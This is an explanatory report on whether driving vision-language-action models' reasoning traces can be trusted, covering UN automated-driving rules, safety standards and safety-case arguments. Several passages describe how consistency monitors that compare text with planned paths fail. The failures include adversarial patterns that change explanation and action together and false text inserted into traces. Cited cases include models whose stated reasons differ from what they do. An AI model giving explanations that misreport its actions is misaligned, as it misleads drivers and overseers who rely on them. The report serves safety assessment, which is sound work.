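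An attacker can also change both the explanation and the action, as Fernandez and colleagues designed their roadside patterns to do. A monitor that compared the two would then often find that they agree. Fog can have the same effect. Priyadershi and Frtunikj found a link between changed explanations and path deviation, but it doesn't help here. They compared each foggy run with a clear one, and a car driving in fog has no clear images to compare against.

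Training for consistency doesn't remove these failures either. In *Commit2Drive*, Zhang and colleagues distinguish runtime monitors, which flag or reject mismatches, from earlier training methods, such as those for SimLingo and Alpamayo-R1, which encourage the text and path to agree. As such training improves, the text and path will agree in a larger share of the remaining dangerous plans, and the monitor cannot detect those.

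If separate sensors can detect a red light or a pedestrian on the crosswalk well enough to check the text, they can also check the path directly, as AutoAgent0 does. The text would then be most useful for catching mistakes before they create a physical hazard. In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, the model's text described a lane change to the left, but its path swung across a junction towards the oncoming lanes. A consistency monitor could flag that path even if the lanes were empty and a distance monitor had no vehicle to detect.

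## What regulators and standards ask for before a car may drive itself

On 24 June 2026, WP.29, the UN forum for vehicle rules, adopted the first worldwide rules for automated driving systems. These systems do all of the driving under conditions that the manufacturer specifies, such as certain roads, speeds and weather. The rules come in two versions with matching technical requirements, Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185. Neither appears to require a system to explain its decisions.

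### What the manufacturer has to show

The rules depend heavily on evidence from the manufacturer. At a UN meeting in March, Japan's representative said the rules rely less on strict tests with pass marks than on a safety management system, a safety case and monitoring in service. The minutes are in *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that collects UN meeting documents.

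Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the January draft, describes each part. The safety management system covers how the company handles safety from development through use on the road, and internal and outside auditors must review it periodically. The safety case must show that the system is free from unreasonable risk, with evidence from simulation, test tracks and real roads. The manufacturer must also show that its simulator is credible. Nguyen and colleagues' results with Alpamayo 1.5 in CARLA suggest that this could be difficult for a driving VLA. After sales begin, the manufacturer must monitor the cars, investigate safety-relevant events and report them to the authorities. Each car must also store data about its automated driving.

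The draft also says the car must not cause a collision, must detect and respond to relevant objects and events, and must try to reduce the severity of any collision it cannot avoid. Sidley notes that the draft sets no numerical performance requirements and doesn't mandate any particular technology. A model that writes a reason before it brakes therefore faces the same requirements as KE:SAI's model, which writes nothing.

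The system must be free from unreasonable risk and at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". Consumer Reports (2026), a US consumer organisation, objected that comparing the system with a hypothetical driver is insufficient without objective criteria for the comparison.

In documents on GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission has presented research on measures of risk, tested on recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. One measure, the distance to the vehicle ahead, separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, meaning it would rank a crash as riskier than a stretch of normal driving about 88 per cent of the time. Such measures could show that a car follows too closely, but not whether the reason it gives for braking is true.

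A false explanation might not count as a reportable problem. Proposed guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would define reportable performance issues as those that affect the system's ability to drive within its declared conditions. If a model generated the explanation "slow down for the pedestrian" on an empty street but drove normally, the error would probably fall outside that definition.

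### Two instruments with different legal force

The two versions belong to different treaties, because some countries approve cars before sale and others let manufacturers certify their own.

| | UN Regulation No. 185 | Global Technical Regulation No. 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 1958 Agreement | 1998 Agreement |
| Effect | Countries that apply it recognise one another's approvals | Each country begins its own process to adopt all or part of it |
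| Who checks the car | The authority that grants the approval | Depends on national law |
| Position in December 2026 | Still a draft | Established on 24 June 2026, but not binding on manufacturers by itself |

On 30 July, the United Nations (2026) formally notified governments of the draft of Regulation No. 185 and gave them six months to object. Unless more than one-fifth of the treaty's parties do so, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027. A country can also accept it but delay applying it. In June, UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* had reported that the rules would enter into force in roughly a month, which was too early for Regulation No. 185.

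The Global Technical Regulation has more political support than legal effect. Twelve parties voted for it, including the EU, the UK, the US and China, and three abstained, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). A country that cannot adopt it must tell the forum why in writing, according to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator.

Authorities still have to work out how to apply the rules consistently. In September, Britain pointed out that some requirements in Regulation No. 185 have no matching assessment instructions. Another British paper considers whether a supplier could have its driving system approved separately from the car. This would suit a company that sells driving models to several carmakers, because authorities wouldn't have to repeat the whole assessment for each car. But the paper warns that a supplier might withhold information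 and that legal responsibility could be unclear. With a driving VLA, the carmaker might then have the model's text but not the weights it would need to find out whether the text affects the driving.

### The EU, the UK, the US and China

Since 2022 the EU has let manufacturers seek approval for fully automated vehicles in certain uses, with a limit of 1,500 registrations a year for each vehicle type. In March 2026 it began to lift the limit, starting with cars that park themselves at up to 30 kilometres per hour. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), national approval authorities or their technical services assess the system, and the authority sets the pass and fail criteria.

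One of the parking tests resembles the interventions researchers use to test explanations. The tester puts an object in the car's path, and the car must stop. The tester then removes the object, and the car must continue. A car that stopped for some other reason would fail the second step, much as Motional's car did when researchers took away the traffic cone. Without reading the model's explanations, an authority can therefore test whether an object causes the braking.

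The UK Parliament passed the Automated Vehicles Act in 2024. Before the Act, the Scottish Law Commission considered the standard of a competent and careful driver along with two alternatives. Some of the people it consulted thought all three were too low. TRL's *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* describes research towards a dataset that would help regulators check a manufacturer's safety claims.

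American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA can investigate defects once the cars are on the road. *Compliance Evidence in the Automotive Supply Chain* (2026) points out that most of the evidence therefore emerges after sale, through reports to the regulator, whereas European authorities collect much of it beforehand. NHTSA had proposed adapting two existing safety standards to automated driving, but neither change was final by July. It is also revising its voluntary guidance, has proposed safety cases as one of the topics, and is accepting comments until July 2027. Consumer Reports warns that without independent assessment, a safety case in this system could become an "unreviewed self-attestation".

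China is writing national rules that build on the UN draft. Its representative told a UN meeting in January that these rules contain additional and more detailed provisions, according to minutes on GlobalAutoRegs.

### Cars with a supervising driver

The new UN rules do not cover assisted driving, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. A car can steer, brake and accelerate for long periods and still count as assisted if a human driver has to supervise it. Separate UN rules apply to these systems. The systems assist the driver but never replace them, according to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. The driver remains responsible for controlling the car.

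A developer could therefore put a driving VLA on the road as driver assistance without the safety case that the new rules require for automated driving. An unfaithful explanation could do more harm in such a car. If the screen shows "stop for the red light" but the planned path doesn't slow the car, a driver who trusts the text may wait too long before braking. In the US, NHTSA collects incident reports on both kinds of system, so it might learn of a resulting crash, but only afterwards.

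### A record of a drive is not an explanation

The duty to store data is the closest the UN rules come to a duty to explain. According to minutes on GlobalAutoRegs, a UN working group said the data is stored mainly to evaluate safety and identify when the automated system was in control. The data can also help settle liability, but the group did not treat that as the primary goal. A May 2026 proposal on GlobalAutoRegs calls for recording camera images from 7 seconds before an event to 7 seconds after it, and UN experts adopted a revised version. The manufacturer must also supply information for interpreting the data.

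An investigator can use that information to learn what a recorded value means, but not why the car acted as it did. Suppose a car hits a pedestrian on a crosswalk. The images may show the pedestrian, and other data may show that the automated system was driving and didn't brake. But the record would look the same whether the model missed the pedestrian or detected the pedestrian and planned a bad path anyway.

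Storing the reasoning trace would add an exact record of what the model wrote. If it wrote "keep lane, the road is clear", investigators would have a lead, but they would still need to find out whether that sentence, or the error behind it, affected the path. To test this with an intervention, they would need the exact version of the model, the random seed and all of the model's inputs, not only fourteen seconds of images.

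The UN rules do not appear to require a driving system to explain itself. Neither NHTSA's summary of the draft nor UN News' account of the adopted rules lists such a requirement, and discussions since the adoption also suggest that there is none. In October, Japan proposed that the UN group consider requirements specific to end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model performs the whole driving task. Japan was concerned that people have little insight into how such a model decides, that its behaviour is hard to reproduce and that investigators may be unable to find the cause of an accident.

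### Rules for learned components

The rules apply to learned components because they apply to the whole driving system, whatever technology it uses. The draft did contain a statement on artificial intelligence, which two industry associations sought to clarify in December 2025, as GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2025) shows. But a later paper on GlobalAutoRegs lists several gaps for end-to-end AI under Regulation No. 185:

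- The regulation has no explicit requirements for the quality of training data.
- If a monitor has itself learned to recognise unfamiliar conditions, the manufacturer should need independent evidence that it works.
- Track tests should check that the car stays within safe limits, since a learned model may not follow the same path twice.
- It is unclear what a software identification number identifies after the weights or the training data change.

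The last gap would directly affect the crash investigation. If two sets of weights had the same number, investigators might test the wrong model.

The Netherlands has proposed handling such problems with a management system for AI, which would regulate how a company collects data, develops models and controls changes. This would avoid separate test procedures for each AI product. But a company could follow every procedure and still produce a model whose explanations have little to do with its driving, unless one of the procedures tested for this.

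Another UN group has drafted a list of 23 risks from AI in vehicles. The April 2026 version on GlobalAutoRegs includes black-box behaviour and domain shift, and matches each risk with standards that might help. The group responsible for the driving rules expects binding changes to take at least two rounds of amendments, with final drafts due by January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

### What the four technical standards cover

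Developers also use technical standards to argue that a car is safe. Four are especially relevant. They can cover an unfaithful explanation, depending on how it could lead to harm, though none is specifically about explanations.

| Standard | Subject | When an unfaithful explanation would matter |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Harm caused by faults in electrical and electronic systems | When a fault caused it, such as corrupted memory |
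| ISO 21448 | Harm without a fault, because the system's design or performance is inadequate or people misuse it in foreseeable ways | When it hides a weakness in the driving, or a person relies on it |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Harm caused by errors or inadequate outputs of AI in road vehicles | When the text can affect how a vehicle behaves |
| UL 4600 | Safety cases for autonomous products | When the developer uses the explanation as evidence |

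Suppose a model outputs "slow down for the pedestrian" but slows only because its ego state shows that the car is already braking. The hardware and software work as designed, so ISO 26262 would not help a developer find the problem.

ISO 21448 is more useful here. A model that relies on this shortcut might not brake when the car is travelling at a steady speed, and the standard would cover this weakness even if the model gave no explanations. But the explanations make the weakness harder to find, because testers who read a sensible reason may conclude that the model responds to pedestrians. The standard also covers foreseeable misuse, such as a remote supervisor deciding not to intervene because the explanation mentions the hazard.

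ISO/PAS 8800 deals with AI more directly. BSI's *Road vehicles. Safety and artificial intelligence* gives its scope as undesired safety-related vehicle behaviour caused by inadequate outputs, systematic errors or random hardware errors of AI elements. A reasoning trace is an output of an AI element, but an error in it falls within this scope only if it can lead to unsafe behaviour. That could happen if the planner uses the trace, as Alpamayo 1.5's does to some extent, or if a runtime monitor relies on it. The scope also includes AI outside the vehicle that can indirectly affect its safety, so it could cover a large cloud model if developers use that model's explanations to train or evaluate the smaller model in the car.

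UL 4600 gives assessors the most direct way to challenge an unfaithful explanation, because it covers the developer's argument as well as the product. If a developer cites the sentence about the pedestrian as evidence that the car brakes for pedestrians, an assessor can ask for proof that the pedestrian caused the braking. The assessor has much less reason to ask if the developer doesn't use the explanations.

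*Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes all four standards as hard to apply consistently to complex systems that learn from data. ISO/PAS 8800 is still a preliminary specification, and GlobalAutoRegs' *AI-Enabled Road Vehicles* gives 2029 as the date for a full ISO 8800.

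## Building a safety case for a driving model that explains itself

A safety case sets out the developer's argument in writing and shows which evidence each claim depends on. An assessor needs this record to challenge the argument. The developer of a driving VLA must also decide whether to use the model's own sentences as evidence.

### Claims, evidence and defeaters

Many developers draw their safety cases as diagrams in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines six main elements. The examples here are invented.

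| Element | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A claim that is either true or false | The car yields to pedestrians on crosswalks |
| Context | The conditions under which the claim applies | City streets with a limit of 50 km/h, software version 4.2 |
| Assumption | A statement the author deliberately leaves unproved | The brakes work as specified |
| Strategy | How smaller claims add up to a larger one | Argue separately for daylight, darkness and rain |
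| Justification | Why the author considers a claim or strategy acceptable | Accident records show that light and rain matter most |
| Solution | A reference to evidence | Report on track tests with a moving dummy |

Arrows connect each goal to whatever supports it, and no goal may support itself, even through a chain of other goals. SCSC stresses that drawing an argument in GSN doesn't make it true. Developers sometimes use GSN only to document decisions they have already made, according to *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025), a study by the University of Warwick and the self-driving company Wayve.

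Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assurance 2.0* (2020) responds to this weakness with a method that makes authors search systematically for defeaters, which are reasons why their own argument might fail. The method also restricts each step of an argument to one of five kinds: making a vague claim specific, replacing a claim with an equivalent one, splitting it into parts, calculating a result or bringing in evidence. Side claims justify the steps. If the author splits the pedestrian claim into daylight, darkness and rain, for example, a side claim has to state that these cover all the conditions in which the car will drive.

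*Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes three kinds of defeater. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, such as a recording in which the car failed to yield. An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence, such as a test dummy that reflects radar better than a person does. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think the claim doesn't follow from the evidence, even if the evidence is sound. For example, all the tests may have taken place in daylight when the claim also covers the night.

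The developer must either refute each defeater or openly accept it as a residual doubt. Until then, according to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), the case is incomplete and doesn't support its top claim. Some authors summarise progress as x|y, where x is the number of defeaters they have resolved and y the number they have identified. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) notes that this score doesn't define how much confidence each resolved defeater adds. A score of 9|10 could be reassuring or alarming, depending on how serious the remaining defeater is.

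### RAISE, an argument about instructions

RAISE appears to be the only published set of safety-case patterns for driving VLAs. A pattern is a reusable argument with blanks for the details of a particular system. Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) developed RAISE in *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* and tried it on SimLingo, the model that learned to follow instructions by training on several possible futures for the same scene.

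Yu and colleagues began with a standard hazard analysis, in which the analyst lists what the system is supposed to do, how each function could go wrong and what would happen in different driving situations. The analyst then rates each hazard by its severity, its likelihood and how easily somebody could control it, and sets safety goals for the most serious ones. Yu and colleagues listed five functions for SimLingo, including processing camera information, commenting on the driving situation and rejecting dangerous instructions. They combined these with nine situations, such as crossing an intersection, overtaking and reversing.

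Their extension adds "safe events", which describe what should happen when a user gives a safe instruction. These are needed because a car could avoid obeying dangerous instructions by refusing every instruction, but it would then be useless. Safe events receive no risk rating because the analysis treats them as harmless.

This analysis leads to two argument patterns, one for showing that the system rejects dangerous instructions and one for showing that it accepts safe ones. In the example, the top goal is that SimLingo is safe enough to use. The stated context is that SimLingo drives in the CARLA simulator with a camera as its sensor, among vehicles and pedestrians that behave randomly. The goals beneath the top goal are to reject dangerous instructions and to accept safe ones, and each is divided by driving situation. For an intersection, the developer would have to show that the car refuses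 an instruction that could cause a crash there.

The context limits the top claim to a simulator, so the argument doesn't support using SimLingo on a real street. One reason for accepting safe instructions, to avoid penalty points, also applies only in the simulator. Yu and colleagues recognise that the safety of an instruction depends on the situation, and they call for each instruction to be explicitly labelled safe or dangerous. But "turn left" can be safe when the passenger says it and dangerous two seconds later, when a pedestrian steps off the kerb. A complete argument would have to show that the car can abandon an instruction it has already accepted.

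Commentary is one of SimLingo's five listed functions, but RAISE develops arguments only for instructions and leaves explainability to future work, along with ambiguous or adversarial language. The difference between instructions and commentary matters especially for SimLingo, because Zhang, Shum and Breckon found in *Commit2Drive* that its path follows outside instructions far more reliably than its own commentary. A developer could therefore find some evidence for an argument about instructions, but the same argument about commentary would fail.

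### Four uses of an explanation

How faithful an explanation has to be depends on what somebody does with it.

| Use | What the reader wants to know | How much faithfulness it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Informing a passenger | What the car is about to do, and whether anything is wrong | Little, if the text fits the scene and the manoeuvre |
| Debugging | Where to look for a fault | Some, because engineers can test each lead |
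| Accident investigation | Why the car acted as it did on one occasion | A great deal, but only for that occasion |
| Evidence of safe decisions | Whether the car will act for the right reasons in situations nobody has tested | A great deal, in all the conditions the claim covers |

A passenger who reads "slowing for the pedestrian" mostly wants to know that there is a pedestrian and that the car is slowing. Grounding and reasoning-action consistency are enough to establish both, even if the braking depended more on the ego state than on the pedestrian.

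An engineer can tolerate some false explanations, because testing a wrong lead only wastes time. The greater danger is an explanation so plausible that the engineer stops looking. An investigator can't tolerate false explanations, because the finding may determine who pays or whether a fleet stays on the road. The investigator also needs to know what mistakes the model made. The explanation "The road was clear" is useful if the model drove on because it represented the road as clear, but misleading if it detected a pedestrian and planned badly.

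Using explanations as evidence of safe decisions is the most demanding use, because a safety case has to predict how the model will behave on future drives. The link between text and path has to hold on all of them, including drives in fog, on unfamiliar streets or under attack. Researchers have found the link to be weakest in those conditions.

Even explanations used only to inform passengers can do harm if they make people trust the car too much. Yu and colleagues write that explanations increase passengers' sense of safety, but they tested no passengers. Feeling safer is a benefit only when the car is safe enough to justify it. Over-trust means relying on the car when it is about to fail. Trust ratings after a smooth ride can't reveal that, so an experiment has to include failures and record whether people step in.

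Two of the studies already described partly address this question. In Motional's tests, the safety driver wrongly concluded, without reading any explanation, that the car had recognised a cyclist. A screen that displayed "stopping for the cyclist" would have strengthened that belief. In the experiment that Zablocki reports, however, counterfactual explanations helped people discover a hidden flaw in a driving classifier. Explanations can therefore reduce misplaced trust when they show what a decision depends on. But the explanations in that experiment were altered images, not sentences, and nobody was supervising a moving car.

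A direct test of over-trust would show supervising drivers the same drives in a simulator. One group would see no text, another would see the model's own reasoning, and a third would see a plain description computed from the planned path, such as "not slowing". In a few drives, the model would write that it was yielding and then fail to brake. If drivers who read the model's reasoning braked later in those drives than drivers who saw no text, the explanations would have caused over-trust. The third group's results would show whether a simple, accurate display of the plan could prevent this. For passengers without a brake pedal, the test would need a different measure, such as whether they press the stop button.

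### Using the reasoning trace as evidence

Suppose a developer wants to argue that its car yields to pedestrians at crosswalks. It has recordings of 10,000 encounters, and the model generated a reasoning trace in each. The numbers are invented, but a developer with many fluent traces would find this argument the easiest to write.

| Element | Statement | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Goal 1 | The car yields to pedestrians on crosswalks in its path | Goals 2, 3 and 4 |
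| Context | City streets with a limit of 50 km/h, one software version | – |
| Strategy | Argue that the model detects the pedestrian, decides to yield and carries out the decision | – |
| Goal 2 | The model detects pedestrians | The trace mentions the pedestrian in 9,900 encounters |
| Goal 3 | The model yields because of the pedestrian | Those traces give the pedestrian as the reason |
| Goal 4 | The path carries out the decision | A consistency monitor accepted 9,800 pairs of text and path |

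There are at least seven defeaters for Goal 1, although each figure sounds impressive and a reader with no reason to doubt the traces might accept the goal.

| Defeater | Kind | Evidence for taking it seriously |
|---|---|---|
| The ego state slowed the car, and the pedestrian made no difference | Undercutting | Song and colleagues' model without images did about as well as the one with images in scenarios with crossing pedestrians |
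| The monitor accepts paths that don't carry out the decision | Undermining | The best monitor that Yu, Feng and Elbaum tested without slow, heavy computation missed many mismatches or raised many false alarms |
| The text stays the same when bad images change the path | Undercutting | This happened in 26 per cent of Alpamayo R1's runs with the strongest noise |
| An attacker can change the text and the path together | Undercutting | Patterns on simulated bus shelters did this |
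| The recordings leave out pedestrians that nobody labelled | Undermining | Labelling software can miss the same people as the model |
| Further training can weaken the link between text and path | Undercutting | Rewarding only the reasoning lowered consistency in *Alpamayo-R1* |
| The car sometimes states that it will yield and doesn't | Rebutting | Alpamayo 1.5 did this in an edited scene with a cyclist |

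The developer cannot refute the first defeater by pointing out that the car slowed down in the recordings. That would use the braking to show that the explanation was true, and then use the explanation to show why the car braked. GSN forbids this kind of circular argument. To answer the defeater properly, the developer could erase the pedestrians from the recordings and check whether the car then drives on. If it does, the developer has direct evidence that the car responds to pedestrians, and the argument no longer needs the explanations.

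The same happens with most of the other defeaters. To show that the text can be trusted in fog, the developer would have to compare it with what the car does in fog, and those tests would support Goal 1 by themselves.

The argument is tempting because a model that explains itself generates new traces on every drive at little expense, whereas every track test costs money. Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2026), in *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design*, discuss the risk of collecting evidence before deciding what the argument needs. Developers then tend to build the argument around whatever evidence is available, a bias that the paper links to severe incidents in aviation and elsewhere. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* recommends that developers draft the argument at the start of the design and revise it together with the system. RAISE is exposed to the same bias because the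 last step of its procedure is to search existing documentation for something that fits each remaining goal.

### The same claim without the trace

A developer can instead support Goal 1 with three kinds of evidence that tend to fail for different reasons.

| Goal | Evidence | Defeater that remains |
|---|---|---|
| The car yields in staged encounters | Track and simulator tests, each repeated without the pedestrian | Dummies and simulated pedestrians differ from people |
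| A separate system brakes if the model doesn't | Tests of a radar- and lidar-based monitor in scenes where the model failed | Both may miss the same pedestrian |
| The car yields in service | Encounters counted with separate sensors, for each software version | Rare conditions seldom occur |

The staged tests should vary the car's speed, the light and the moment at which the pedestrian becomes visible. They should include cars travelling at a steady speed, since a model that relies on the ego state gets no advance hint there. Repeating each test without the pedestrian guards against a car that brakes at every crosswalk. If the car yields in all of n independent encounters, and p is its real chance of failing, the probability of such a perfect record is

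$$(1-p)^n$$

If a car fails in 1 in 1,000 encounters, the chance that it gets through 3,000 independent encounters without a failure is about 5 per cent. So 3,000 encounters without a failure would let the developer claim, with 95 per cent confidence, that the car fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 encounters of the kind it tested.

That isn't good enough for a city where the car meets hundreds of pedestrians a day, so the second goal matters. Suppose the model fails in 1 encounter in 1,000 and the monitor misses 1 pedestrian in 100. If their failures are independent, both will fail together in 1 encounter in 100,000. The failures probably aren't independent, because a person in dark clothing behind a parked van is hard for any sensor to detect. If the monitor misses 1 in 10 of the pedestrians that the model also misses, the joint rate rises to 1 in 10,000. The developer therefore has to test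 the monitor on the model's own failures, not on ordinary scenes. The safety case also needs a goal for the monitor's false alarms, because needless braking creates a different hazard.

Once the car is in service, the developer has to count pedestrians without using the driving model's output. Otherwise, a pedestrian the model misses is never counted as an encounter, so the miss doesn't lower the car's score.

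The reasoning trace is still useful in this version. Engineers can use it to choose which scenes to test. In the sample that Yu, Feng and Elbaum examined, paths that contradicted reliable text were unsafe far more often than paths that followed it, so searching for contradictions would find dangerous plans much faster than sampling at random. A sudden rise in mentions of pedestrians who aren't there could be an early sign that an update or a new city has degraded the model's performance. After a crash, investigators can treat the trace as a hypothesis to test. If the text were false in any of these uses, the developer would lose time or miss a warning, but the support for Goal 1 would be unaffected.

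The trace can also add to what the developer must prove. If the text affects the path, as it does to some extent in Alpamayo 1.5, the safety case needs another goal, that false text cannot stop the car from yielding. To test this, the developer inserts "the road is clear" into the trace while a pedestrian is in front of the car. Alpamayo 1.5 failed this test in Nguyen and colleagues' simulated trials.

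### How many miles it takes

In-service data seems to offer a simpler argument, which is to let the cars drive and count the deaths. If deaths occur at a constant rate of r per mile, the probability of none in N miles is

$$P(0) = e^{-rN}$$

Setting this to 5 per cent gives rN = ln 20, or about 3. After N miles without a death, the developer can therefore claim with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below about 3/N. To show that a car is at least as safe as the average American driver, the developer needs N to be about 3 divided by the human rate. The first three rates below come from NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities And Fatality Rate* (2026). The last comes from Potter's *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History*, a news report on NHTSA's figures.

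| Period | US deaths per 100 million miles | Miles needed without a death |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1.26 | 238 million |
| 2024 | 1.19 | 252 million |
| 2025 (projected) | 1.10 | 273 million |
| First half of 2026 | 1.02 | 294 million |

The full-year figure for 2025 is the better benchmark because in recent years the rate has been higher in the second half of the year. A fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving 50,000 miles a year, would need about five and a half years to cover 273 million miles. The required distance grew by about 35 million miles between 2023 and 2025 as human driving became safer.

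Even a car twice as safe as the average driver would probably fail the test. Over 273 million miles, it would be involved in 1.5 deaths on average and would have only a 22 per cent chance of none. After one death the bound becomes about 4.7/N, so the fleet would need 431 million miles to support the same claim. After two deaths it would need 572 million.

The national rate is a rough benchmark in other ways. NHTSA estimates that state rates in the first quarter of 2026 ranged from 0.38 in Alaska to 1.60 in Mississippi, which would put the requirement between 188 and 789 million miles, depending on the state. The national rate also divides deaths by the miles of all vehicles. When two cars collide and one person dies, that death is divided by the miles of both cars, but a company that counts every fatal crash involving its cars divides the whole death by its own miles alone. A fleet that drove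 exactly like everybody else would therefore look worse than the national average.

The pedestrian claim requires even more miles. If pedestrians accounted for one death in six, the pedestrian death rate would be a sixth of the overall rate, and the car would need to drive about 1.6 billion miles without killing a pedestrian.

All these calculations assume that r stays the same, and a software update can change it. Suppose a fleet has driven 273 million miles without a death and the developer then retrains the model. If the new version drives 10 million miles without a death, those miles alone show that the rate is below 30 per 100 million, about 27 times the human rate. The developer can count the older miles only with a separate argument that the update made the car no more dangerous. In conventional software, engineers can sometimes show that changing one part doesn't affect another. Retraining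 can change any of a network's weights, so an update meant to improve lane changes could also affect how the car responds to pedestrians. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, add that a system's owner may not control its updates if another company maintains the model. A carmaker that buys its driving model from a supplier could be in this position.

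Domain shift weakens the evidence even if the software stays the same. Let $w_i$ be the share of the recorded miles driven in condition i, and $v_i$ the share in the place where the cars will drive next. The bound for the new place is

$$r_{\text{new}} \le \frac{3}{N}\,\max_i \frac{v_i}{w_i}$$

If 1 per cent of the 273 million miles were in snow and the next city has snow on 20 per cent of its miles, the ratio for snow is 20, and the bound rises from 1.1 to 22 deaths per 100 million miles. The cars may be safe in snow, but 2.7 million miles are too few to show it.

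### Waymo's safety case

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the United States, does not judge safety by deaths alone. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes the twelve criteria that Waymo uses to review each new release. These criteria form the branches of its safety case, and several correspond to parts of the rebuilt pedestrian argument.

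| Part of the pedestrian argument | Closest criterion at Waymo |
|---|---|
| Staged encounters | Collision avoidance tests, which compare the car with a reference driver in conflicts that others start |
| Separate monitor | None of its own, though system safety and verification cover the car's architecture |
| In-service data | Predicted collision rates by severity, and continuous monitoring of the fleet |
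| The pedestrian claim as a whole | A review of notable events with pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users |
| Needless braking | Rates of improper stops, slowing and stranded cars |
| Reasoning trace | None |

To predict collision rates, Waymo combines real collisions with simulations of how near misses could have ended. Collisions and near misses are much more common than deaths, so they can reveal a change in safety after far fewer miles. But the predictions then depend more on the simulator, so doubts about its accuracy become possible defeaters for the safety case.

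Waymo also treats approval as a way to limit risk. It can introduce a release gradually, cap the fleet's miles and divide them among cities according to how well it understands each one. This is a practical way to handle updates, because a new version with little evidence behind it drives few miles. Favarò and colleagues say that a single event has blocked or restricted a deployment in the past.

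Different people write the safety case and the methods it examines, partly to help find defeaters and avoid confirmation bias. However, everyone who sets the targets and approves each release works for Waymo, and the paper gives no numerical targets. Readers can therefore judge whether the criteria are sensible, but not whether a particular release met a demanding standard. Waymo (2025) announced that the testing company TÜV SÜD had audited its safety case programme against industry best practice and standards. The announcement describes a review of methods and processes, not an independent measurement of how safely the cars drive.

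### Whether a car has to explain itself

Waymo's criteria support the view that explanations are unnecessary. Favarò and colleagues wrote them to apply to any driving technology, and none requires the car to explain its decisions. The new UN rules don't appear to require this either. Supporters of this view can add that driving examiners judge human candidates by what they do, and that people's accounts of their own decisions are often rationalisations. If a car yields to pedestrians in tests, has an independent system that brakes when it doesn't, and keeps yielding in service, a sentence explaining each decision adds little.

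The opposing view starts from Chen and colleagues' point that the conditions a self-driving car may meet are too varied for anybody to test them all. Every safety case therefore has to extend results from tested situations to untested ones, which is much harder without knowing why the car behaved well. Lee and colleagues write that engineers in older industries manage this by designing a system to a precise specification and understanding how its components behave. Large neural networks have neither a precise specification nor components that engineers understand in this way, so arguments that depend on understanding each component don't fully apply.

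In Motional's cyclist example, the planner chose a path that would have ended in a collision, but the car stopped every time, so a record of its behaviour would have looked perfect. That record would have correctly described the car as a whole, including its emergency braking, but it would have been seriously misleading to anyone who changed the emergency braking or used the planner in another vehicle.

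Aurora, which develops driverless trucks, responds to this concern by writing some traffic rules into the system as "invariants", such as stopping at red lights, and letting the system learn from expert drivers within those limits. Aurora's *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025) calls this "Verifiable AI". An assessor can read a rule and test whether the vehicle follows it without relying on the system's explanations, although a rule about red lights doesn't help if the system fails to detect the light. The structure of Aurora's published safety case doesn't depend on explanations either. Its five main claims are that the vehicle drives proficiently, fails safely, keeps improving and withstands misuse and unavoidable events, and that the company is trustworthy. Aurora tailors the claims to each new type of vehicle or way of operating, which limits how far it has to extend old evidence.

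The two views conflict less than they seem to, because each concerns a different kind of explanation. Critics of unexplained systems want to know what a car's behaviour depends on. A reasoning trace is a written explanation that may or may not contain this information. Developers can get some of it without any text, by removing a pedestrian from the scene, changing the ego state or covering a camera, and recording how the car's path changes.

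The evidence a safety case needs depends on how far its claim goes beyond the tests. For a fleet that stays on the same streets with the same software, observed behaviour and monitoring can provide most of the evidence. If the developer retrains the model or moves to a city with snow, the old driving record supports much less. For snow, the safety case needs either new encounters with pedestrians in those conditions or evidence that whatever made the car stop for pedestrians on dry streets still works. The model's explanation, "Yield to the pedestrian", would provide that evidence only if the developer had already shown that the explanation and the braking stay connected in snow.
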